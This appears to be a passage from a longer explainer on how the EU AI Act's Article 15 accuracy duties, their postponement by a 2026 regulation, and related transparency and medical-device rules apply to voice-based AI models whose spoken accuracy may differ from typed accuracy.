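The accuracy rules in Article 15 of the EU's AI Act apply only to systems that the Act classifies as high-risk. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, these systems must have an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness and perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. Their instructions must state their level of accuracy and how it is measured. They must also be as resilient as possible to errors and inconsistencies, including any that arise from interacting with people.

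Article 15 doesn't mention input channels. Its requirement that systems perform consistently "throughout their lifecycle" more naturally refers to changes over time, though someone could argue that a system performs inconsistently if it gives worse answers by voice. The duty to state accuracy is a better basis for reporting each channel separately. If 90% of the questions in the invented example were typed, overall accuracy would be 84.4%, which would mislead anyone who uses only voice. But the article doesn't clearly prohibit a provider from giving one overall figure.

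The article leaves much of the detail to benchmarks and measurement methods that the Commission is supposed to encourage. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal challenges and shortcomings in the article's provisions on robustness.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these duties. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which National Law Review says include employment, education and credit assessment. For AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices, they apply from 2 August 2028. A high-risk system already on the market before the relevant date comes under the rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities have a separate deadline of 2 August 2030. Adding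 a voice mode to an existing system could therefore bring it under Article 15, if the addition counts as a significant change.

The bookkeeper's assistant is probably not high-risk, since answering tax questions for a private firm doesn't resemble those uses. The law firm Paul, Weiss reports that the Commission has published draft guidelines on which systems count as high-risk. Under the 2026 regulation, a function that only assists users is not a safety function, so a car's voice assistant doesn't become high-risk just because it is in a car.

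But adding voice could put a system in the high-risk category for another reason. Annex III covers emotion recognition systems, so a bank that added software to detect frightened callers might take on duties for its phone line that it doesn't have for its text chat.

The 2026 regulation distinguishes between types of input in one place, its list of codes for the kinds of AI that official assessment bodies may be qualified to examine. The list has separate codes for machine-learning systems that process audio, text, and images or video, but these codes exclude generative AI, which has a single code of its own. The EU could therefore approve a body to assess multimodal assistants without the codes showing whether that body has any expertise in speech.

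The transparency duties in Article 50 took effect on 2 August 2026 despite the other delays, according to the law firm COBALT. OpenAI also requires developers who use its realtime models to tell people that they are talking to an AI, unless this is obvious. Neither rule requires callers to be told whether the assistant is less accurate by voice.

The postponement doesn't suspend the EU's existing medical-device regulation, which requires a device to perform as its maker intends under normal conditions of use. If a company sells a diagnostic assistant for use by phone, tests with typed symptoms would be weak evidence that it meets that standard. A system that only books appointments is unlikely to count as a medical device, so a clinic can't assume that a regulator has checked its accuracy.

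Developers' guidance leaves a similar gap. OpenAI's steps for moving to a new realtime model include comparing conversations from before and after the change, but not comparing spoken requests with typed ones. A clinic or telephone company that buys a voice agent can ask for that comparison in the contract. It can also ask for separate results for each task and group of speakers, and for a new test whenever the supplier changes the model.
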